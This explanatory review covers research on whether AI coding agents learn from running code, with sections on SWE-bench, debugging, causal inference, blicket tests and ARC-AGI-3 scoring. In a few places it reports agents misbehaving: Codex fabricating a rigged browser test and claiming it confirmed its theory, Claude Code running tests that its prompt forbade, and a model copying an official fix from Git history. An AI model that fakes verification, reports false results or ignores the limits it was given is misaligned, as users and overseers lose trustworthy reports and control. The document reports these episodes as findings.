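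This setting favoured reading. A typical faulty program had about 12 lines before the rewriting, and the agents could see everything that affected its behaviour. They may also have recognised the puzzles, because the rewriting left the descriptions unchanged. Daxerer and colleagues say that the findings don't apply directly to large repositories or vague specifications.

### Banning execution during repairs

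Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, did the corresponding experiment on real repositories. They began with 7,745 public logs from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four agents and twelve models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet. Tests passed more often late in a session than early. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents' understanding improved as they worked, but an agent that kept changing its patch until something passed would produce the same pattern.

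They then ran 3,000 repairs themselves. Three agents each attempted 200 bugs, 100 from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified, under five conditions:

- Banned: the prompt forbade running tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.
- One run or three runs (two separate conditions): the prompt set a budget for test runs.
- Cost-aware: the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to consider whether each run was worth the cost.
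- Unrestricted: the agent could run whatever it liked.

Even under the ban, the agents could search and read the whole repository and use a basic Python interpreter. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table shows the percentage of bugs each agent fixed.

| Agent and benchmark | Banned | One run | Three runs | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
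|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Unrestricted execution raised the two commercial agents' success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points over a ban on running code, and left OpenCode's unchanged. Of 600 pairs of attempts, 547 ended the same way with and without execution. The agent succeeded only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens under the ban and took about half as long.

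None of the differences between the ban and unrestricted execution was statistically significant, but with 100 bugs per comparison, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, passed a formal test of equivalence to within five points. Claude Code also tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug despite the ban in its prompt, and roughly half of those attempts gave it a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Claude Code condition on Verified with software that blocked test commands. The agent fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 when unrestricted, which is consistent with either no benefit from execution or a modest one.

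The benefit may have been small because the commercial agents apparently worked out many of their repairs from the bug report and the source code. Any test they ran afterwards would then only have confirmed the repair. In the logs, they made just one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether it could run code. When they fixed a bug both with and without running code, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition.

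This experiment resembles the comparison with a copy that gets no feedback, except that Lin and colleagues scored repairs and didn't ask for predictions. Claude Code might have learned a lot about Django from its test runs without any of it affecting the one patch it had to write. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about whether agents need to run code to fix these bugs than about whether they learn from running it.

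### How far the result generalises

The most obvious alternative explanation is memorization. SWE-bench draws on well-known public projects such as Django and SymPy, and a model that was trained on a fix doesn't need to experiment. In the first of two checks for this, Lin and colleagues compared each agent's patches for the same bug with and without execution. Only 24% were identical for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to be the main explanation. But a model could have memorized which function was at fault and still write the repair differently each time.

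Second, they point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, yet it did about equally well with and without execution. I don't find this very reassuring, because Verified is a subset of the older SWE-bench. The projects' maintainers had published the fixes long before Verified came out, so the model could have seen them in training. OpenCode also fixed so few bugs that removing execution could not have lowered its score much.

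Models can be exposed to these bugs quite directly. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, note that the developers of Nemotron-3-Ultra list SWE-bench Verified among the public sources for its training data. In an early run of their experiment, the same model searched a repository's Git history, found the official fix and applied it. The researchers then removed the history from every repository. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two earlier analyses of SWE-bench in which success rates fell by more than half after researchers excluded leaked solutions and tests too weak to catch wrong patches.

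Someone usually writes a bug report after running the program and seeing it go wrong, so an agent that gets the report but runs nothing still starts with the result of another person's experiment. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents without this information often failed to find bugs they could have fixed. Its 200 tasks involve finding and fixing unreported bugs in web applications. The best of 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks. When five of the agents got a detailed description of the bug, all five passed about 96%.

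The bugs in Lin and colleagues' experiment were also mostly small. Of the 100 from Verified, 62 needed a change in only one place and 13 needed changes in four or more. Claude Code fixed six of those 13 with execution banned and three with unrestricted execution, but 13 bugs are too few to show whether execution matters more for larger repairs.

Newer models have superseded both commercial models in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The newer models may need to run code even less for bugs of this kind, as Sol's results on the LeetCode puzzles suggest, or they may be better at using what they observe. The older models' results don't show which is true.

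### Where running code clearly helps

Some information isn't in the source code. Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *debug-gym*, give the example of a script that downloads a table of passengers and calculates the median of a column called "Price". It crashes because the table has no such column. The table is on the web, so an agent can't learn the column's real name by reading the script. In the example, the agent pauses the program just before the crash, prints the column names, sees "prix" and corrects the script. The live contents of the online shop's cache aren't in the source code either.

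Yuan and colleagues tested whether a debugger helps agents fix bugs, using 300 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite. Their basic agent could view files, rewrite code and run the tests. A second agent could also use pdb, Python's debugger, and a third got pdb only after five attempts at rewriting the code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rates were 37.2%, 48.4% and 52.1%. With o1-preview, they were 10.7%, 30.2% and 30.8%. All three agents could run the tests, so the improvement came from seeing the program's internal state, or at least from the extra steps the agents took to inspect it.

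This seems to conflict with how rarely the agents in the LeetCode experiment used a debugger. But the basic agent in debug-gym had no command line. With one, an agent can see the same values in other ways, such as by adding a print statement and rerunning the program. Magnuson and colleagues compared the two tools on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With a command line, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B each fixed 56.7%. With a debugger instead, Nemotron-3-Ultra fixed 49.6% and GPT-OSS-120B fixed 40.3%.

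In any single pair of runs, the debugger appeared to solve some bugs that the command line couldn't. Chance can produce this on its own. If each agent fixes a particular bug half the time, one run of each will make it look like a bug that only the debugger can solve a quarter of the time. Magnuson and colleagues therefore ran every agent three times and estimated how often at least one of two attempts would succeed. If the command-line agent fixes a bug with probability p and the debugger agent with probability q, then

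chance with one run of each = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

chance with two command-line runs = 1 − (1 − p)²

With Nemotron, two command-line runs solved 62.7% of the bugs on average, while one command-line run plus one debugger run solved 60.3%. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 64.7% and 60.0%. The debugger therefore didn't let either model solve a separate class of bugs.

Observing a running program can still help agents that already have other tools. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports gains of 6.2% to 18.5% from giving existing agents a more convenient way to inspect a program as it runs. In one of its cases, a bug made Django's template engine ignore its setting for escaping HTML. Nothing crashed, so there was no error message to help locate the faulty code, but the values at run time revealed it.

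Execution also helps agents correct their own mistakes. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the code of four machine-learning papers and asked agents to restore them, run the experiments and report the results. With one function missing, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 8.3% of the time when it followed a fixed sequence of steps, and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions and keep debugging. For o3-mini, the figures were 27.8% and 33.3%. The first attempt crashed in 69.4% of the agents' runs, and 18.6% of runs crashed at first but ended with correct code. The freer agents could also choose what to read, so execution doesn't explain the whole difference. And fixing a crash in code an agent has just written may teach it little about the rest of the system.

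GPT-4o gained far more than o3-mini here, and Daxerer found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with disguised LeetCode bugs. Optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8%, but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. A weaker model has more to learn from a run, if it can use the output. In debug-gym, GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had pdb from the start than without it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, OpenCode did best when limited to one test run. With unrestricted execution, test output crowded its context, and it often failed to produce a patch.

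### Passing a test without learning what the program should do

Test results are the most common form of execution feedback, but they can be a poor guide to a program's purpose. One bug in debug-gym comes from a tool that edits a chosen line of a file. People number lines from 1, but Python's indexes start at 0, so the tool subtracts 1 from the number it receives. If asked to edit line 0, which doesn't exist, the tool gets −1, Python's index for the last line, and silently edits that line instead.

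Suppose the only test asks the tool to edit line 0 and expects an error. An agent could pass it by adding a check that rejects only 0, but a request to edit line −3 would still change the fourth line from the end. An agent that had learned the actual rule, that valid line numbers run from 1 to the length of the file, could predict what should happen for any number. Both agents would pass the test, so a pass doesn't show which one wrote the patch.

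This is the weak-test problem, and it was common in Lin and colleagues' experiment. They looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix both with and without execution. Among the failures in which the agent had tested its patch, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's included at least one passing run. This is a loose measure, because the passing run might have involved an unrelated test or an earlier version of the patch. Even so, the agents often got encouraging feedback on wrong patches.

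By a rough calculation, such a pass is only weak evidence that a patch is correct. Claude Code fixed about 66% of the bugs. If every correct patch passes at least one of the agent's own tests, and 81% of wrong patches do too, then seeing a pass raises the probability that the patch is correct from 66% to about 70%. For Codex, it doesn't raise the probability at all, because every wrong patch had a pass too.

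Tests that an agent writes for itself are especially prone to this, because the agent can carry a misunderstanding of the bug report into both the patch and the test. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that mistaken expectations in these tests can also misdirect a repair. An agent may then change correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

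Better tools for writing tests don't necessarily solve the problem. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) tested Mini-SWE-agent with three specialised generators of reproduction tests, which should fail on the faulty code and pass after the fix. The agent resolved fewer issues overall with each generator than with its usual method. One generator, AssertFlip, produced valid tests for 70% of the issues, but the agent resolved only two more of those issues than before. The paper's explanation is that an agent may stop at a partial repair once the one test passes.

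A project's existing tests can be more informative, because they record behaviour that its maintainers want to keep. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), giving two agents a small, relevant selection of existing tests increased the number of issues they resolved by 8.0% and 9.4%. Both improvements were statistically significant. The agents could already run code, so the benefit came from having better tests to run.

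## How agents choose experiments and interpret the results

A coding agent can run a test suite twenty times and learn nothing about the program, either because the runs don't test anything it is unsure of or because it misreads the output. The number of runs in a log is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent has learned. Which commands it ran and what it concluded from them matter more.

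### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, distinguishes seeing from doing. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happened to be true. It can differ greatly from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x true, whatever x would otherwise have been.

Suppose customers of the online shop upload photos with their reviews, and some uploads fail. The shop has an old upload library and a new one. Its log records which library handled each upload and whether the upload failed, but not the size of the photo, so an agent reading the log sees only the last column of this table:

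| Library | Failures, large photos | Failures, small photos | Failures, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 160 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) |
| Old | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Large photos fail 20% of the time and small ones 2% of the time with either library. The shop sends most of the large photos to the new library, so the new library's overall failure rate in the log is more than four times the old one's.

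An agent that trusts the log will switch everything to the old library and expect about 3.8% of uploads to fail. If it first replays the same 2,000 uploads on a copy of the site, using the old library every time, about 202 will fail, as many as before. P(fail | old), calculated from the log, is 3.8%, but P(fail | do(old)), measured in the replay, is 10.1%. They differ because photo size affected both the choice of library and the outcome in the log, whereas the agent chooses the library in the replay, so size no longer affects that choice.

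About 180 of the 202 failures involve large photos, so size is the main suspected cause. But large photos could also differ in other ways, such as coming from one model of phone. The agent can test this by padding some small photos with blank data and changing nothing else. If a fifth of them now fail, size is the cause.

If the log had recorded photo sizes, the agent could have compared photos of similar size and ruled out the new library as the cause without an experiment. Pearl worked out when this kind of correction is valid, but it requires knowing what to correct for and having a record of it. Coding agents are better placed than most scientists to experiment instead. An agent can often restore a snapshot of a program and run it again with one thing changed, which an epidemiologist can't do with last winter.

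### Which test to run

An experiment is informative if the explanations still in play predict different results for it. Expected information gain puts a number on this:

G(x) = H(F) − E[ H(F | x, y) ]

Here F is the unknown explanation, x is a test, y is its result, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With n equally likely explanations, H is log₂ n. The agent doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages the remaining uncertainty over the possible results.

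Suppose a release switches on four new features and the site crashes. The agent knows that two of the features are responsible, but not which two, or whether either one is enough to cause the crash or both are needed. With six possible pairs and two possible rules, there are 12 explanations, or 3.58 bits of uncertainty. The agent can restart the site with any combination of the features turned on.

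| Features on | Explanations that predict a crash | Left after a crash | Left after no crash | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| Two | 6 of 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| All four | 12 of 12 | 12 | – | 0 bits |

Testing with one feature on has a 25% chance of leaving 3 explanations (1.58 bits) and a 75% chance of leaving 9 (3.17 bits). The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.25 × 1.58 + 0.75 × 3.17 = 2.77 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Switching on all four features only repeats the crash. Switching on two divides the explanations evenly, which is the best a yes-or-no test can do.

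These figures change if the agent has overlooked some explanations. An agent that assumes either feature is enough by itself considers only six explanations. It calculates that testing one feature is worth 1 bit and testing two is worth 0.65, so it will prefer the one-feature test, which is actually less informative. The formula also ignores how long each test takes. If restarting with two features takes an hour and restarting with one takes a minute, the agent should test one feature first.

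### Learning from somebody else's experiments

A learner might need to carry out an experiment itself, or watching might work just as well. The classic evidence that acting matters is a 1963 study in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For about three hours a day, each pair went into a striped drum. One kitten walked in a harness, and a system of bars carried the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface and to avoid a steep drop. The carried kittens didn't, although they caught up after two days of running free in the light.

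The experiment doesn't prove that perception requires action, though it is often cited as proof. It used few animals, and the carried kittens may have paid less attention to a scene they couldn't affect. Some later experimenters found that kittens could learn to judge depth while sitting still if they had something lively to watch. The skills tested also depend on knowing how one's own steps change the view, and a carried kitten gets no information about that. An agent that reads another agent's log has more information than the carried kitten did, because the log contains the actions as well as the results.

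In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to find out which of four objects switch on a machine. Some participants chose their own tests. Each of the others had a partner from this group, and either watched the partner's tests and results or proposed tests but saw the partner's results. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers.

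The watchers had the same evidence as the people they watched, so the 24-point gap must come from how the two groups used it. Someone who chooses a test usually has a hypothesis in mind that the result will support or contradict, whereas a watcher has to guess why the other person chose it. As with the kittens, the watchers may also have concentrated less. The proposers' score is harder to interpret, because anyone who mistakes another person's result for the result of their own test learns something false.

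Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued for passive learning in a 2023 paper, *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*. They trained networks only to imitate records of an expert, without letting the networks act. The expert first changed variables to find out which affected which, then used what it had learned to reach a goal. When the networks could act at test time, they experimented successfully, even with causal links and sets of variables that had not appeared in the records. Language models did something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

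This undermines the argument that language models can't experiment because they learned from text. But the records had to include interventions that someone had made, and the networks still had to run their own experiments at the end. A model can learn how to isolate a fault by reading about other people's debugging, but it can't learn that way which of this release's four features is crashing the site.

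### The blicket test

Samiei's machine is a version of the blicket detector, which the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. Some of the objects are "blickets". Under an OR rule, any blicket switches the machine on, and under an AND rule it takes all of them together. (The four features of the crashing site are the same puzzle.)

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket test into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could put one object on the machine or take one off at each of up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule. A program that chose each action for its expected information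 gain solved every game under both rules, so the AND rule isn't inherently harder.

To find out whether the models were running bad experiments or drawing bad conclusions, GX-Chen and colleagues gave them records of other agents' experiments with eight objects. Under the AND rule, every model did better with the ideal program's records than with GPT-4o's, so bad experiments were part of the problem. But most models still made mistakes with the ideal records, even though those records ruled out every wrong answer. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which got nearly everything right from good records but was sometimes less efficient than random actions when it explored for itself.

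Adults also tend to assume an OR rule, while four-year-olds accept an AND rule when the evidence points to it. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they didn't test this. To correct the bias, they had a model list many hypotheses, treated them as equally likely, and told it to eliminate as many as possible with each action. With enough hypotheses on the list, the gap between AND and OR disappeared.

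The models in Samiei's study chose their own tests with four objects and had to name both the blickets and the rule. The table shows how many games they got both right in.

| Participant | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
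| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under both rules. In the AND games it solved, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for people who solved them. There are 32 possible combinations of blickets and rule, so even a perfect experimenter may need five tests. Samiei and colleagues define the "top" human participants as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten that group, though they stress that the models remained below it under the AND rule.

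The 24 games are six arrangements played four times each, so the models' scores are less certain than they look. Still, the range from 1 to 22 is too wide to be due to chance. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and current agents probably find games with four objects easy. The older result that language models can't handle AND rules no longer holds in general.

### Looking for counterexamples

People also tend to run tests they expect to confirm what they already think. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960. He told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but that triple fits both rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it would also get a yes.

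In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models similar puzzles, each with 45 turns to propose a triple and state a guess. They counted how often a model tested a triple that its current guess ruled out. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, about one in eight of its tests were of this kind, and it found the rule in 41% of puzzles. When it was also prompted to construct triples opposite in some respect to the last one, the share of such tests rose to about one in three, and its success rate rose to 61%. Across the models that reason before answering, two prompts like this raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Models that answer immediately gained little or got worse.

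Jhaveri and colleagues also found that disconfirming tests correlate with success, but stronger models might run more of these tests and also succeed more often. The effect of the prompts is better evidence that the tests help, although the prompts also made most of the reasoning models write more per turn, which could account for some of the improvement. Switching on Qwen's reasoning raised its success rate but made it test fewer counterexamples, so a model can get better at these puzzles without becoming less biased toward confirming tests.

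Testing a case that fits the guess can also be useful. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that if the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess may well break the rule. Suppose an agent thinks an import fails for all dates in February, when it fails only for 29 February. The agent would expect 3 February to fail, but the import would succeed and refute its theory. A test is informative when rival explanations imply different results, and an agent can't judge that without having some rivals in mind.

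### Altered laws of physics

Experiments with blickets and number triples give yes-or-no results. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) sets a problem closer to science. An agent chooses inputs to a simulated experiment, reads the measurements, and has to find the formula that relates them. The formulas are real physical laws with changes, such as a different exponent in the law of gravitation, so remembering the textbook version isn't enough. The benchmark has 108 altered laws from 12 areas of physics. Each appears alone and inside two more complicated systems, which makes 324 tasks.

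GPT-5, the best of the eleven models, found a formula of the right form in 75.9% of tasks. Its accuracy was 90.3% for the simplest laws on their own and 40.3% for the hardest laws in the most complicated systems, where no other model exceeded 17%. Even the lowest level of measurement noise tested cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. More noise lowered it further, although the submitted formulas still predicted the measurements about as well. The model was finding formulas that fitted the data but weren't the law, much like the transformer that predicted planets' motion without recovering Newton's laws.

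Zheng and colleagues then let the agents write and run Python to analyse their measurements:

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% |

GPT-4.1 used Python largely for arithmetic, which it was bad at. GPT-5-mini, whose score fell from 53.1% to 48.1%, used it mostly to fit curves. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models found a formula that fitted well enough and stopped looking for a better one. Once Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code, it used phrases such as "what if" less often in its reasoning, relative to words such as "verify", and wrote little more than half as much text per task. Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. GPT-5's drop of 2.6 points is also not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

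Agents in both conditions could run simulated experiments, and Python only helped them process the measurements, so the result isn't evidence against execution feedback. It suggests that a convenient way to fit data may affect how agents search for explanations. A familiar risk is that adding a parameter to a model can reduce its error without improving the explanation.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on misleading data in *CausalGame*, a benchmark of games in which the agent plays a drone designer who runs small experiments. The agent must tell causes from correlations and notice hidden biases. As an example of a misleading correlation, the researchers cite early records that seemed to show high altitude protecting people from cholera, when the real cause was contaminated water lower down. All 29 agents consistently failed to recover the causal relationships they needed.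 GPT-5's success with blickets doesn't imply that agents can cope with skewed evidence, because a blicket machine responds the same way every time and only the objects affect it.

### Experiments with only one possible result

In practice, agents rarely have a well-defined set of hypotheses to test. They have to set up experiments as well as choose them, and a badly designed experiment can look convincing. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the commit that introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex first named a commit from after the period in question, then at least one more that was obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. When Luu asked Codex to prove or disprove its theory, it reported that a test had confirmed the theory.

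Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the commit and broken after it. When Luu tried the two versions by hand, the bug did not behave that way. Codex had recorded the video in an artificial browser environment built to produce the apparent bug. Luu calls the episode a series of lies. An environment built to fail after a chosen commit will fail there whichever commit caused the bug, so the test has an expected information gain of zero, like the restart with all four features on.

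Luu's attempt by hand was a real experiment because it could have succeeded or failed. The next commit that Codex named was the right one. This one case can't show how much the failed demonstration helped, because Codex might have been working through a list of candidates. Luu still found that the agent had saved a lot of time.

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu measured whether naming a testing technique makes agents test better. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts. One had no extra instructions, and others told the agent to use fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of random input), write its tests first, or formally prove properties of the code. Four further conditions supplied longer written guidance. Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs whose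 code passed every hidden test.

No technique stood out, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average. Writing tests first did badly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence. The agents mostly either put the tests they would have written anyway into the technique's format or used the technique in a way that missed its purpose. For example, they tended to prove irrelevant properties when using formal methods, and their random tests generated many inputs that the program rejected immediately.

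For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and a program might mix up their order. The agents tested this feature with four identical streams, which give the same output in any order. Four different streams would have caught the error with no extra work. At the higher effort level, the agents' code generally passed their own tests, but this was little assurance that the code was right, as with the self-written tests in bug repair.

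Luu gave the agents instructions like those someone with no testing expertise might give, so the comparison doesn't show that these techniques are useless to agents. Guidance that Luu wrote to steer the agent away from its usual habits did reasonably well. A person who understands fuzzing knows which mistakes it is likely to catch. The agents apparently knew how to write a fuzz test but didn't work backwards from possible mistakes to the inputs that would reveal them.

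### When a result doesn't change the agent's approach

An agent may also run a good experiment and ignore the result. In AutumnBench, some models identified a contradiction but kept their rule anyway. More informative experiments won't help an agent that ignores their results, so this problem needs a different remedy from bad experiments.

An agent is sometimes right to doubt a result, however. Suppose it is 95% sure that its patch is right, and its test fails for 10% of correct patches and 90% of wrong ones. After one failure, it should still be 68% sure. After a second independent failure, it should be only 19% sure. So it is reasonable to rerun the test once before abandoning the patch, but not repeatedly. If both failures come from the same broken test setup, they aren't independent, and the agent should check the setup instead.

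Researchers can use logs to measure how often agents get stuck, but can't always tell why. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,500 attempts by Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Search loops, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test, occurred in 56.1% of failed attempts and 41.1% of successful ones.

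Search loops, in which agents keep reading when they should be testing, may not be the reason they fail. The loops were about twice as common on the hardest bugs as on the easiest (67.6% against 34.2%), so difficulty may cause both the loops and the failures. Final checks were a poor sign of success, since agents ended without a recognised test in 63.2% of successful attempts and 58.2% of failed ones.

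Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, built software that monitors an agent, detects when it is repeating itself or overlooking an error message, and adds a reminder to what the agent sees. In one case, an agent ran the same search three times in a row, got a reminder, and switched to running the tests. Across 1,350 attempts by three models to fix 90 bugs, 61.6% to 90.9% of justified reminders about longer unproductive stretches led to a real change of approach, but the proportion of bugs fixed hardly changed.

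So getting stuck is at least partly a matter of attention. A short message can redirect that attention, but this didn't increase the number of correct patches, perhaps because the agent had no better idea to switch to. In a smaller pilot study, Yang and colleagues also found that reminders could interfere with a sensible response. When the testing tool pytest was missing, an agent without reminders installed it, but with reminders the agent first tried to write a workaround and installed pytest only after several more failures.

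Recent models have similar trouble with longer and less clearly defined work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests that the research group Epoch AI built from its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

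That preference could help explain why the models relied on first attempts. An agent that rates its first approach too highly has little reason to try a second, and if it does, it may not recognise that the second is better. A research plan also lacks the unambiguous signal that a failing test gives, so the agent has to decide what would count as evidence that the plan is bad.

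## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A coding agent fixing a bug can read a report of what to fix and study the source code before it runs anything. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, get no such help. They see a grid of coloured squares and a few controls, and have to find out what the controls do, what the objects are and how to win. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish nearly all the games it was tested on, usually in fewer moves than people needed.

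### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation describes the design of its benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Each game lets the player use some or all of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, although an action may set off a short animation. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They assume players have only what they call core knowledge, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce, that things can be inside or outside other things, and that some objects pursue goals.

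Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but were more lenient with tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

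Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So when ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The benchmark has three sets of games:

- The public set has 25 games, which anyone can play. They are easier than the others.
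- The semi-private set has 55 games, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models through their online interfaces.
- The fully private set has another 55, for a competition.

The hidden games deliberately use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize's official leaderboard excludes public scores.

### Scoring by moves

An agent's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

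S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h is the median for the people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people completed it). If the median person takes 30 actions on the fourth level of a six-level game and the agent takes 50, the agent scores (30/50)² = 0.36, or 36%. Without squaring, it would score 60%, so squaring increases the penalty for extra actions.

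Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more, and the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. The fourth level therefore contributes 0.36 × 4/21, or 6.9 percentage points, to the agent's score for the game. At human pace it would have contributed 19.0 points. An unfinished level scores zero, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

The 1.15 in the formula limits the reward for finding a shortcut. If people take 20 actions and an agent finds a 2-action exploit, the ratio of 10 is capped at 1.15. Squaring that gives 132%, although the text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper puts the maximum for a level at 115%. A second cap prevents fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. An agent that completes four of six levels can score at most 10/21, or 47.6%, for that game.

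On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any completed level therefore scores at least 4%, and a very low total means the agent rarely completed a level. Finishing only the tutorial of a six-level game, in as many actions as a human, scores 4.8% for that game. An agent could get a benchmark score of 0.5% by doing this in about one game in ten and completing no levels in the rest.

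ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, not thinking or tool calls, so an agent gains by working out what a move will do before making it. In software work, an agent usually loses almost nothing by running a test again.

### Why games are a cleaner test than repairs

Lin and colleagues' coding agents could apparently work out many repairs just by reading the code. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has no written rules to read and no bug report based on somebody else's experiment, so it would have to guess if it couldn't see the results of its moves. If an agent consistently does well on a hidden game, it must have got information about that game's rules by playing it.

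The score is less useful for explaining failure, because exploring badly, misreading the grid, inferring a wrong rule, pursuing the wrong goal and planning poorly can all lower it. AutumnBench separates prediction from planning, at least partly, by testing them with different tasks.

A modest score also doesn't require much understanding. In a preview competition in 2025, the final scores came from three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by recording the frames it had seen and which actions led from one to another. Both used trial and error, exploring as many possibilities as they could to find a winning combination. This approach got further than the best language models did in March, although on far fewer games.

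### Three ways to get the rules wrong

In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of public games along with the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

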